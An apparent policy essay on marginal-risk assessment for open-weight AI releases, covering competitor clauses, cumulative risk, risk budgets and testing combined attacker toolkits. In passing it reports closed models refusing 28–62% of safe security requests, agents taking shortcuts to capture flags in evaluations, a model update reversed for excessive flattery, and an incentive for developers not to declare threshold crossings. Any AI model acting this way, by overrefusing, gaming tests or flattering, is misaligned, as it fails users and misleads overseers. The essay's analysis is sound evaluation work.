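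Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong case that their models won't make attacks with such weapons significantly more likely, even if someone steals the weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, but promises to stay in line with them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

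Anthropic's new policy reverses the effect of uncertainty about rivals' safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to find that a rival lacked equivalent safeguards before it could relax its own, so it would stay strict if in doubt. Under the new policy, the stricter standard binds only when Anthropic is confident that others meet it, so if in doubt the company follows its own plan.

Anthropic's reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Another reason, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that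 could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite wrote that earlier versions had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

These are serious arguments, and a promise a company would abandon under pressure is worth little. But Anthropic benefits commercially from being able to continue, and the old rule at least required a finding that someone else had failed in a specified way before Anthropic could do so.

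Anthropic's new policy keeps a fixed-date baseline only for judging whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. For that judgment, Anthropic asks what a team could do otherwise, for instance in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors can still affect how much Anthropic does in response once a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic now also publishes reports on the overall level of risk, including its reasoning on whether the benefits justify it, but it no longer promises to keep the risk below a limit regardless of what others do.

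OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI still measured its Astra model against that framework's Critical threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

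In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that sentence but still lets the company lower its recommended security for model weights if similar public models are less secure, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The second condition in effect permits an open-weight release without comparison with any baseline.

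### The EU Code and California's law

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety measures, which limit harmful use of a model, and Commitment 6 covers security measures, which protect the weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 seems to let companies judge security risks relative to open models. They found it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks, and the Act does not settle the question.

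The distinction makes some sense. Guarding a model closely against theft achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. Safeguards on a popular service can still help, because many of its users would never find or install the open model.

Only the unclear part matters to a developer about to publish weights, because theft is no longer a concern after release. Tse and colleagues note that, under the Code, such developers should still evaluate models that pose systemic risk, run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents. Anyone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

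Because of the concession on security, an open-weight release could reduce what closed developers have to do to protect models of similar capability. The usual way of measuring the release's marginal risk leaves out this effect.

California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that lowers its safeguards under a competitor clause would probably argue that it is following its framework. Regulators would have little to check that argument against, because all twelve companies the paper assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often relying on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

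### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The company policies above cover open and closed models together. Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework specifically for open-weight releases. It asks developers to compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. The comparison then determines how much scrutiny the release gets:

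- A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model that matches them should go through standard tests.
- A model well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry.

This scale shifts as closed models improve, so the same model could need standard tests in January and simplified ones in December without becoming any less useful to an attacker. The scale also ranks models by capability, which overstates what attackers can get from closed services with working safeguards.

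The decision to release depends on a separate classification into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for likely modified versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages, to approved users only, or through an API while evaluating a release of the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyber offence or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

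The red zone makes no exception for a model whose equivalent is already public, so as written it is stricter than the competitor clauses. If a developer learns only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the response has to come from hosting platforms and others.

Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it or how. In the invented example, suppose a government will accept an increase of at most 5 points. The closed model with safeguards adds 2 points for people who already have search and existing open models, so it passes. The same model without safeguards adds 12, so publishing its weights would break the limit.

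The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. It requires an overall judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, and how well society can absorb the harm. Two assessors could follow it faithfully and reach different answers. Z.ai also has an interest in the result. The framework's example of good practice is the company's own staged release of GLM-5.3, which ended with Z.ai publishing the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

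Because small increases can add up over successive releases, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. They don't say how often to do this or which way the threshold should move. One developer could tighten its standard out of concern about total risk, while another could loosen its standard because it concludes from the same trend that attackers already have most of what they need.

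## How small increases add up across releases

Company policies and official rules mostly judge one release at a time, but attackers keep every model they have downloaded. Suppose five open-weight models, A to E, come out over about a year. C is model M from the earlier example, and A and B are the open models attackers already had when it came out. People with only search complete the simulated task 4% of the time. A regulator lets a developer publish any model that raises the success rate attackers can already reach by no more than 5 percentage points.

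| Release | Success with search and all open models so far | Added by this release | Total rise since search alone | Success with a closed model assumed to have no safeguards | Added when measured against that closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 3 points | 3 points | 12% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 3 points | 6 points | 17% | 0 |
| C | 13% | 3 points | 9 points | 22% | 0 |
| D | 16% | 3 points | 12 points | 27% | 0 |
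| E | 19% | 3 points | 15 points | 32% | 0 |

Every release passes, but by the last one people complete the task almost five times as often as they did with search alone. Nobody has decided that this 15-percentage-point rise is acceptable.

### A limit on each release and none on the total

It is tempting to blame the current baseline, because it moves up after every release. But the subtraction is sound. Write s₀ for the success rate before the first release and sₖ for the rate after release k. Release k adds mₖ = sₖ − sₖ₋₁, and the additions sum to

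m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ = sₙ − s₀

because every rate in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example, 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19 − 4. Margins measured against what attackers really have on each release day therefore add up to the true total. The regulator's mistake was to limit each release without keeping a running total. A limit of 5 points per release allows a rise of 25 points over five releases and 50 over ten.

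A limit expressed as a ratio is worse. If each release may raise the current success rate by up to a quarter, five releases could take it from 4% to 12%, and ten could take it to 37%, because each increase builds on the last. Risk could grow exponentially in this way when assessors use existing models as the baseline, a danger that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns about. The ratio limit would also block A, which raises the rate by 75%, and approve E, which raises it by 19%, although both add 3 points.

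Small increases are also harder to detect than their total. If each of the five releases had its own trial with 75 people per group, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the trials found a significant difference. A single trial of that size comparing search alone with all five models would have about an 84% chance of detecting the total increase. To reach the usual 80% power, a trial needs about 70 people per group to detect the 15-point total, and about 2,500 per group to detect what E adds to the other four.

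The Frontier Model Forum describes this accumulation as "risk creep." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about it and adds that it is hard to estimate how any one release will change risk after deployment.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen advise being ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This is harder with open weights. The developers of A to E can't recall weights they have released, so they can only hold back the next model and help defenders. They would need to start preparing well before they consider the total risk unacceptable.

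### When every release scores zero

Now suppose that all five developers compare their models with the best closed model available at release, and assume that attackers can use it without safeguards. On the five release dates, the best closed model would give success rates of 12%, 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. None of the open models raises the success rate of someone who already has the closed model, so all five developers report an increase of zero. The reported increases add up to zero, although the success rate of people with search and open models has risen from 4% to 19%.

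The sum no longer matches the total because the baseline rises between releases, for reasons that none of the five assessments record. If gₖ is the rise in the baseline between one release and the next, the full sum is

sₙ − s₀ = (m₁ + … + mₙ) + (g₁ + … + gₙ)

Here s is the success rate of the attacker the developers assumed. It rises from 4% to 32%, and all 28 points come from the closed models (8 from the first and 5 from each of the others). The open developers leave this increase out of their assessments because they didn't cause it. The closed developers can leave it out too, because their customers face refusals and bans. The 28-point figure also doesn't apply to real attackers, who gained 15 points from open models that were assessed as adding nothing.

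An assessor can check the reported margins by adding them up. If a year's margins total much less than the measured rise since the start of that year, either something other than those releases caused the difference or the assessments overstated the tools attackers already had.

A margin near zero also doesn't show how high the risk already is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below the company's frontier closed model on biological know-how and troubleshooting, and that other leading open models did about as well. The best models, open and closed, also came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. High test scores don't establish that a model would enable an attack, but it is worrying when models score close to one another and all of them score close to experts.

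### Open and closed developers citing each other

Developers of open models cite closed models as baselines, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and some developers of closed models, such as Microsoft, have policies that let them cite open models in turn.

In the invented example, C's release raises the rate from 12% to 16% for people with a safeguarded closed model, and the rate reaches 22% if the closed provider then drops its safeguards. C's developer can report no increase by assuming that the closed model never had safeguards. If the closed provider then calls its own increase negligible, neither company will have reported a meaningful increase, although the rate rose by 10 points.

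Attackers now have a closed model without safeguards, as the first report assumed, so the developer of a later, weaker open model can correctly report zero marginal risk. Companies' published policies permit parts of this loop, but that is not evidence that any two companies have completed it.

The loop could also begin without anyone deciding to relax safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. An open release could then weaken the closed-model safeguards that its developer, or the next one, counted as part of the baseline.

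The companies could avoid the problem if each described the other's model as attackers could use it on the day of the decision. Then C's developer would report 4 points and the closed provider 6, which add up to the true 10.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways closed developers could lower their standards by comparing themselves with each other. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safety norm and many others relax their standards at about the same time to stay competitive. In a "boiling frog" scenario, each company makes a small reduction that looks reasonable on its own, and nobody notices the total. Williams and colleagues consider both plausible unless a government or another outside body steps in, and expect the gradual version to provoke less immediate public backlash.

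### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, rejects marginal risk as an excuse for risky development. He compares AI companies to a badly run laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that its conduct would not become acceptable if a second laboratory were just as careless. He also objects that the approach undermines cooperation, because developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks instead of each measuring how much it adds to those risks.

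The laboratory comparison is a stronger objection to careless use of marginal risk than to the concept itself. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic in a year. If two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic that year is 21.4%. The second laboratory adds 10 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, so a proper marginal assessment would be grounds for rejecting it. Marginal risk becomes small only when one source of risk makes another redundant, as with open models that do the same job.

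Other fields occasionally reason this way, though Krueger doubts it. Williams and colleagues point out that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think one more laboratory adds fairly little risk, while work on a new pathogen would be harder to justify. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, which AI developers mostly lack.

His more practical objections are stronger. A developer can keep the marginal risk of each release low by making smaller improvements more often. A single model that took people from 4% to 19% would break the 5-point limit, but five releases of 3 points each could get the same result without breaking it. The number of developers also matters. If ten companies each raise risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, even though each can truthfully say it added only 1%.

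Krueger also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. He later agreed that this was too simple, because the developers' risks overlap. But the correction helps his case, because it means that every company's marginal risk can be very small while the total is very large.

### Whether refusing one release achieves anything

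The usual objection is that withholding one model prevents little if equivalent models exist. This can be true when an equivalent is already public. After C comes out, publishing another model that also takes people to 13% adds nothing, provided that attackers know about C, can run it, and gain nothing from using the two together.

The argument that withholding a model prevents nothing because an equivalent exists is weaker when the equivalent is only expected. Suppose three developers are about to publish models that would each raise people's success rate from 10% to 13%. The rate still reaches 13% if one or two of them refuse to publish, and stays at 10% only if all three refuse. Each developer can truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent nothing, but together they could prevent the 3-point increase. Koessler and colleagues worry about this situation when companies count their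 competitors' future systems in the baseline.

In this situation, the best argument for releasing also supports an agreement among developers. A developer that would hold back if the others did could say so publicly and ask them to promise the same. If the others release anyway, it has lost little by offering.

Equivalent models may also exist only because no developer held back earlier. Once B exists, A adds nothing, but withholding A on its release day would have kept people at 4% until B came out. When developers cite existing models as proof that restraint is useless, those models are often the result of earlier decisions to publish.

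### Four ways to divide the total

The first three releases, A, B and C, raise the success rate by 9 points, from 4% to 13%. In the simplest case, each model does everything the earlier ones do and more, so anyone with C gains nothing from also having A or B. Each release's share of the 9 points then depends on how an assessor divides them.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of release | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
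| Remove one and keep the rest | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Each alone, compared with search | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9 |

Scoring models in order of release works for a running total, because the scores add up and each one describes the choice its developer faced at the time. But the scores are a poor measure of how dangerous each model is, because they depend on that order. If C had come out first, it would have scored 9 and the others 0.

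To find out what would change if one model disappeared today, an assessor should remove only that model from the comparison. This is the right calculation for a hosting site considering whether to delete a file, though copies would survive elsewhere. The assessor must not add up the results, because the total leaves out 6 of the 9 points. If someone published an exact copy of C under another name, all the models would score zero.

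Comparing each model separately with search shows how much help it could give by itself. This comparison is useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, because the result doesn't depend on what other companies have done. But the three results add up to 18 points, twice the real rise, because B's 6 points include A's 3, and C's 9 include B's 6.

The Shapley value is the average of what a model adds over every possible order of release. Three models can come out in six orders. A adds 3 points in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its average is 1. When each model can do everything the weaker ones can, you can get the same values by dividing each gain equally among the models that can supply it. All three models can supply the first 3 points, B and C can supply the next 3, and only C can supply the last 3. That gives A 1 point,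 B 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points, and C 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 points.

This method is best for splitting a bill. If a government wanted the three developers to pay $9 million for defences, it could charge them $1 million, $2.5 million and $5.5 million. The developer of C couldn't reduce its share by first publishing a weaker version that took people to 11.5%, because its two models would together account for 6.5 points instead of 5.5.

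The Shapley value doesn't help decide whether to publish, since withholding C would have prevented 3 points, not 5.5. It also takes more work to calculate when models complement each other, because the shortcut no longer works and someone has to measure every combination. Five models have 32 combinations, counting the one with no models, and ten have 1,024.

### The asbestos comparison

In the asbestos case that Williams and colleagues describe, a worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Three of the four methods give strange results here. Removing any one mine changes nothing, because the other four would still have caused the disease. Each mine considered alone also scores zero, because one exposure isn't enough. If the mines are added in order, the second gets all the blame. Only the Shapley value divides the blame evenly, giving each mine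 a fifth.

When several defendants contributed to a harm, the courts that would hold all five companies liable do not apply the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. They hold each company responsible for failing to protect the worker, whatever the others did. A company that defends itself by calculating what would happen without its own model could therefore be correct and still lose in court.

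The comparison with open-weight models is imperfect. No single mine was enough to cause the illness, while C alone takes people to 13%. The mine owners exposed the worker directly, whereas a model's developer would be accused of harm that someone else did with the model. Williams and colleagues think liability could arise when several models contribute to harming one person, as with sexual images made without consent, but they did not attempt a full legal analysis.

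### Running totals

The simplest remedy is to report two numbers for every release, the margin against the current baseline and the total rise since a fixed date. In the example, E's developer would report "3 points, bringing the total to 15". To make the second number comparable over time, whoever keeps the total should record:

- the starting date, and what people could achieve then;
- the task and the kind of attacker, which should stay the same from one entry to the next;
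- the combination of tools that gives the highest success rate, which may include closed models as attackers can really use them;
- any rise since the last entry that comes from better tools or training methods instead of a new release;
- any fall that comes from better defences.

People who work without AI are getting harder to recruit, so anyone adding up the increases across releases may need another way to set a fixed baseline. Murray and colleagues use historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies to estimate what the risk would be without language models. They have experts review each scenario before estimating how much risk the models add. This method works better for common crimes such as fraud than for catastrophes, which have few or no past cases.

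The main objection to limiting total risk is that nobody can measure it well. Williams and colleagues say that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend heavily on context. A running total of the increases across releases avoids part of this problem because it is still a difference between two measured rates, which the assessor can calculate without knowing how many attacks would happen in either case. But setting the limit still requires an estimate of absolute risk.

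### Shared risk budgets

A risk budget is a limit on the total increase in risk, shared by all developers. Suppose a government tolerates a rise of 10 points over the 4% starting rate. A, B and C together raise the rate to 13%, which uses 9 points. D would raise it to 16%, above the 14% limit, so its developer could not publish it.

When the models are simple substitutes, a budget is a ceiling that nobody has to divide up. Any developer may publish a model that leaves attackers at 14% or below, and a model that duplicates C uses none of the budget. This avoids much of the waste of a strict per-model rule, which might block harmless copies.

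Models that complement each other are harder to handle. Suppose two models each raise people's success rate to 12%, but people with both models succeed 17% of the time. The government could allow either model but not both. If it lets the first developer go ahead, companies have a reason to rush. If it reserves part of the risk budget for each company, it may hold back useful models to make room for others that never appear.

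The budget could also be a yearly limit, such as 3 points for all developers combined. Krueger mentioned a permitted rate of increase, though he had not seen anyone propose one. A yearly limit gives defenders a predictable amount of time but lets the total rise indefinitely, while a fixed ceiling eventually stops all stronger releases unless defences improve. If better defences cut the success rate with C from 13% to 11%, 2 points become available again under the ceiling.

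Risk budgets are easier to run inside one organisation. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a budget for one deployed AI system among its data, hardware, and models and algorithms. The method continually estimates how much each part contributes to the risk and changes how the system uses a part when its estimate gets too high. Its guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and it treats total risk as roughly the sum of the parts' contributions. That approximation is unsafe for open models, where adding up separate contributions gives 18 points instead of 9. Also, no one can reduce the contribution of A, B or C after release, so a budget shared by open-weight developers has to work mostly before then.

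### Periodic review

The limit needs periodic review because threats and defences change. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies can review their thresholds to account for changes in the surrounding risk and in how much risk society will accept. But if reviewers raise the limit whenever the total gets close to it, on the grounds that attackers already have these tools, the original problem returns, and risk rises at each review instead of at each release.

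Reviewers can guard against this by continuing to publish the total since the original date, even after changing the limit. They should also say whether they are raising the limit because defences have improved or because they have given up on preventing the increase. Reviews also need to be frequent, because a stronger open-weight model arrives every two months or so, and an annual review could come after all five releases in the example.

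### Who could keep the total

A developer should publish a running total for its own models, but it has little reason to report a number that makes its next release harder to defend. It also can't see how well its rivals' safeguards work. Both versions of the decline in standards that Williams and colleagues describe are more likely when no regulator or other outside body tracks the total.

The Frontier Model Forum is better placed to collect results, because developers already voluntarily share information about extreme risks through forums. It suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to check. That would discourage companies from having the weakest standards, but one irresponsible release could still lower the baseline. In June 2025 the Forum's members were Amazon,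 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A total covering only their models would omit those from the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open weights.

Government testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI are probably best placed to keep a running total of these increases in risk. They can download and test any open-weight model without the developer's permission, and both have already tested Chinese ones. If closed developers cooperate, the testing bodies could also measure what attackers get from closed models with safeguards on. They could start today, without new powers, by repeating the same tests at regular intervals with the best available combination of tools.

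A testing body can't enforce a budget, however, and a national government can do little about a model published abroad. Tse and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI considers shared, standardised risk thresholds urgently necessary, and that nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Until governments agree on a shared threshold, a country that enforces its own limit can control how much risk its developers add, but not the total.

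The size of the risk budget is a political decision. Ziosi and colleagues give the UK's nuclear safety limits as an example of an absolute criterion, since the limits for one plant do not loosen because another is badly run. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be bound by similar limits on AI, accepts that developers should not decide alone how much risk is worth the benefits and that the decision needs public debate.

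## Testing whole combinations of tools

A running total requires measuring how often attackers succeed when they can use everything available on a given date. Testing one model at a time can't provide that rate, because models can perform better together than any of them does alone, and a model can perform better with other software than without it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that connecting a model to tools and running it as an agent can expose risks that are hard to observe when testing the model by itself.

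### The procedure

An assessor can test the attacker's whole set of tools, once without the new model and once with it:

1. Define the task and the attacker. The task should be a harmless simulation of a difficult step in an attack. The description of the attacker should cover skill, budget, hardware and willingness to use monitored services. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* complains that published assessments are often vague about whom they model, which makes them hard to compare.
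2. List everything in the current baseline for this attacker, including derivatives and scaffolds, with version numbers and dates.
3. Build the best combination without the new model.
4. Build the best combination with it, putting in the same effort. Tse and colleagues want assessors of open-weight models to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, meaning the most a well-resourced actor could get from them.
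5. Compare the two success rates, and report both as well as the difference.
6. Repeat the test on a schedule with the same tasks.

Write best(T) for the highest success rate that any selection from the tools T achieves. The marginal risk measured by this procedure is then

best(B with M) − best(B)

In principle, best(T) never falls when the attacker gains a tool, because the attacker can ignore it. A measured rate can fall, however, because an extra tool may waste an automated agent's time. The assessor therefore has to test smaller sets of tools as well as the full set.

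Automated agents do the task in most of these runs, because trials with people are so expensive.

### What separate scores miss

In the invented example, people with search succeed 13% of the time using M and 10% of the time using existing open models. Suppose they succeed 8% of the time using the safeguarded closed model. Tested separately, M looks 3 points better than the best existing tool, and the highest success rate is 13%. But people who have search, the existing open models and the closed model together succeed 12% of the time, and M's release raises this to 16%. The separate tests understate both M's contribution (3 points instead of 4) and the level of risk after the release (13% instead of 16%).

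The score of a combination of tools can't be calculated from their individual scores. If two models each solve 40 of 100 tasks, together they solve between 40 and 80, depending on how far their successes overlap. They may solve more if one helps the other with tasks that neither could finish alone.

Scores from different publications are even less useful for this purpose. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that the main hacking benchmarks are not directly comparable because they differ in their tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, ran the open models in one common set-up but took the closed models' scores from their developers. This is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it would not work for a combination of tools, because someone has to run the combination to measure it.

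### The test grid

The invented example has four tools: search, existing open models, the safeguarded closed model and M. Each can be present or absent, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Almost every real attacker has search, so testers can skip the eight combinations without it.

| Tools besides search | Success without M | Success with M | What M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 13% | 9 points |
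| Existing open models | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Safeguarded closed model | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Both | 12% | 16% | 4 points |

The grid lets the assessor calculate the interaction between any two tools, which is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. M adds 9 points to search alone and 8 when people also have the closed model, so the interaction between M and the closed model is −1. Among people who also have existing open models, it is the +1 calculated earlier. The 2-point difference between these results is a three-way interaction. An assessor who tested M and the closed model without the open models that attackers already have would mistake complements for substitutes.

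Leave-one-out runs show which tools matter with less testing. The assessor starts with all the tools, which give a rate of 16%, and removes one at a time. Removing M lowers the rate to 12%, removing the closed model lowers it to 13%, and removing the existing open models leaves it at 16%.

The existing open models add nothing once M is available, but the test still needs them in the condition without M, where they raise the rate from 8% to 12%. An assessor who dropped them would compare 8% with 16% and report a margin of 8 percentage points, double the true margin of 4.

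### Cutting the grid down

Telling a 10% success rate from a 13% one takes about 1,770 automated runs per arm, the same as the number of people needed in a human trial, so sixteen arms would need 28,320 runs. AISI reported in July 2026 that one long run on its simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, testing all sixteen arms would cost about $2.4 million for one attacker and one task.

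Measuring an interaction takes even more runs, because it is a difference between two differences and so includes the noise of four arms. By the same method, the −6 interaction between M and existing open models would take about 770 runs per arm, and the +1 interaction would take about 35,000. Assessors should therefore use their runs on the combinations attackers would choose, and calculate interactions only where they turn out to be large.

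Averaging M's contribution over all four rows would require fewer runs, because the average uses every run in the grid. The average is 6 points, which about 110 runs per arm would be enough to detect. But it mixes attackers with very different tools and overstates M's contribution for those who have all the other tools.

A better plan is to screen all eight combinations with 150 runs each, then take the two best without M and the two best with M into a final round. The final round needs about 1,180 runs per combination to detect the gap between 12% and 16%. The two rounds total 5,920 runs, about a fifth of the full grid.

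The final round must use new runs, because the top score in a screening round is partly luck. Suppose eight combinations all have a true success rate of 12%. With 150 runs each, the highest of the eight scores will average nearly 16%. An assessor who reported that score would be reporting an improvement about as large as M's that came from chance alone.

Choosing the right tasks can save more runs than choosing the right combinations. The figure of 1,770 applies if every run in an arm has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 80% of the tasks are too hard for any agent, and that agents solve the remaining 20% half the time without M and 65% of the time with it. The overall rates are still 10% and 13%. If both arms use the same tasks in the same proportions, the assessor needs only about 830 runs per arm, because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise. If the assessor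 runs only the tasks that agents sometimes solve, about 170 runs per arm are enough.

The unsolved tasks are still worth a few runs each time, since a much stronger combination would show up there first. *Feyospace-v1* describes a related shortcut, which is to match every task to a similar representative one and use only the representatives for routine tests. This cut the workload by 86.7%.

Published evaluations are much smaller than the grid requires. AISI's short tasks had 350 runs per model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents that takes cost into account, ran 39 challenges three times each, or 117 runs. If all runs had the same chance of success, 350 runs per arm could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 17%, and 117 runs per arm could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 23%. Tests of these sizes can rank models that are far apart, but they would usually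 miss a margin of 3 or 4 percentage points.

### Repeating the same tasks

Suppose the best combination succeeds 12% of the time in January. By June, better scaffolds have raised the rate to 14%, though no stronger model has come out. M's release then raises it to 18%. M's developer correctly reports a margin of 4 points, but somebody who ran the same tasks in January and again after the release would report a rise of 6, including the 2 points from better scaffolds. If each developer uses its own tasks, nobody can add up these changes.

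AISI already does part of this for single models. Its suite has grown to 96 short tasks, but it used a fixed set of 70 in its July comparison to keep the results comparable with earlier ones. When it ran all 96 with a token budget twenty times larger, each open model still matched the same closed models. That is good evidence that the smaller set had not distorted the comparison.

Each round should also include one old combination that never changes. If its score moves, something in the test set-up has changed, and the assessor can correct for it. Open-weight models suit this role because their files stay the same, whereas providers can update or retire closed models. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. A tester who had included the updated version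 in a combination could not have repeated the test after the reversal. For closed models, the record has to include the date and full transcript of each run.

Saturated tasks, which almost every combination solves, make the running total too low. If the best combination already solves 90% of the tasks, no later release can add more than 10 percentage points, however dangerous it is. Saturation also hides differences between combinations. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds using a mid-level model, partly because a frontier model would have solved the easier challenges with any scaffold.

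The remedy is to add harder tasks before the old ones saturate. For one round, the assessor tests the same combinations on both the old and new tasks, so that it can link the two series of results. Reporting each difficulty level separately also helps. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from those that someone with a general technical background could solve to those that need at least ten years of experience. Only 8 of its 70 fixed tasks are in the top level, so that level most needs additions.

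Leaked tasks make the running total too high. Suppose the answers to a tenth of the tasks end up in new models' training data. A combination that solved 12% of the tasks could then solve about 21% without any gain in skill. Older models would not benefit from the leak, so the whole increase would look like part of the new model's margin. Agents in every arm may also inflate their scores by finding published solutions online. Assessors can keep some tasks private and compare scores on the private and public ones.

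Assessors should also check how agents got their answers. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separated genuine solutions of hacking challenges from shortcuts, in which an agent found the hidden text without really carrying out the exercise. Agents reached the stage of exploiting the flaw in 89% of genuine solutions but only 42% of shortcuts. On Cybench, a popular set of about 40 challenges, the typical model found the text 36% of the time. Only 62% of those successes were genuine, so counting only them would reduce the score to roughly 22%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by deleting stray copies of the answers before each run.

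### Tests of combined scaffolds

The experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues resembles the grid, but it combined scaffolds around one model rather than combining models. The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, ran the same model in different scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. They then counted how many challenges each of the 15 possible groups of four scaffolds had solved between them.

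| Set-up | Challenges solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 of 33 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 of 33 | $1,713 |
| GCAI, a minimal scaffold | 10 of 33 | $1,279 |
| CAI, with a fixed set of tools | 7 of 33 | $727 |
| All four, counting any success | 17 of 33 | $8,841 |
| All four, sharing findings | 19 of 33 | $5,480 |

The four scaffolds had 47 successes in total when run separately, but they solved only 17 different challenges, so they were mostly substitutes for one another. Their combined results still covered 2 more challenges than the best scaffold solved alone. Letting them share findings added another 2, a gain that separate runs could not have revealed.

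Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination of scaffolds works best. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Even if the combined system solved all 15 challenges that the best single scaffold solved, plus 4 others, a standard test for paired results gives p = 0.125, which is not significant. Their claim of "comparable cost" holds against Claude Code, but Codex solved as many challenges for less than a third of the money. An assessor would also want to know how many challenges Codex could have solved with four attempts, because repeated attempts also raise a score.

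AISI ran each model ten times on its simulated corporate network, one model at a time. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. Running the same model in several scaffolds would help separate these explanations.

Testing many combinations of tools has been awkward because most testing software handles a mixture of agents poorly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers a common interface that lets different agents be tested on the same simulated networks, which would remove much of the work of building a grid of combinations.

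Some evaluators recognise that combinations matter but still assess models separately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, write that the interplay between open and closed models has fundamentally changed the threat model. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, they tested seven open-weight and six closed models, each on its own. Their results show which models are riskiest, and the laboratory could use the same tasks to test what an attacker could do with an open-weight and a closed model together.

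### Closed models in the test

The closed model is the hardest tool to include because its provider's filters may block even harmless test tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten leading models on security requests at three levels of risk. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two complied with some unsafe requests and distinguished poorly between low-risk and high-risk ones.

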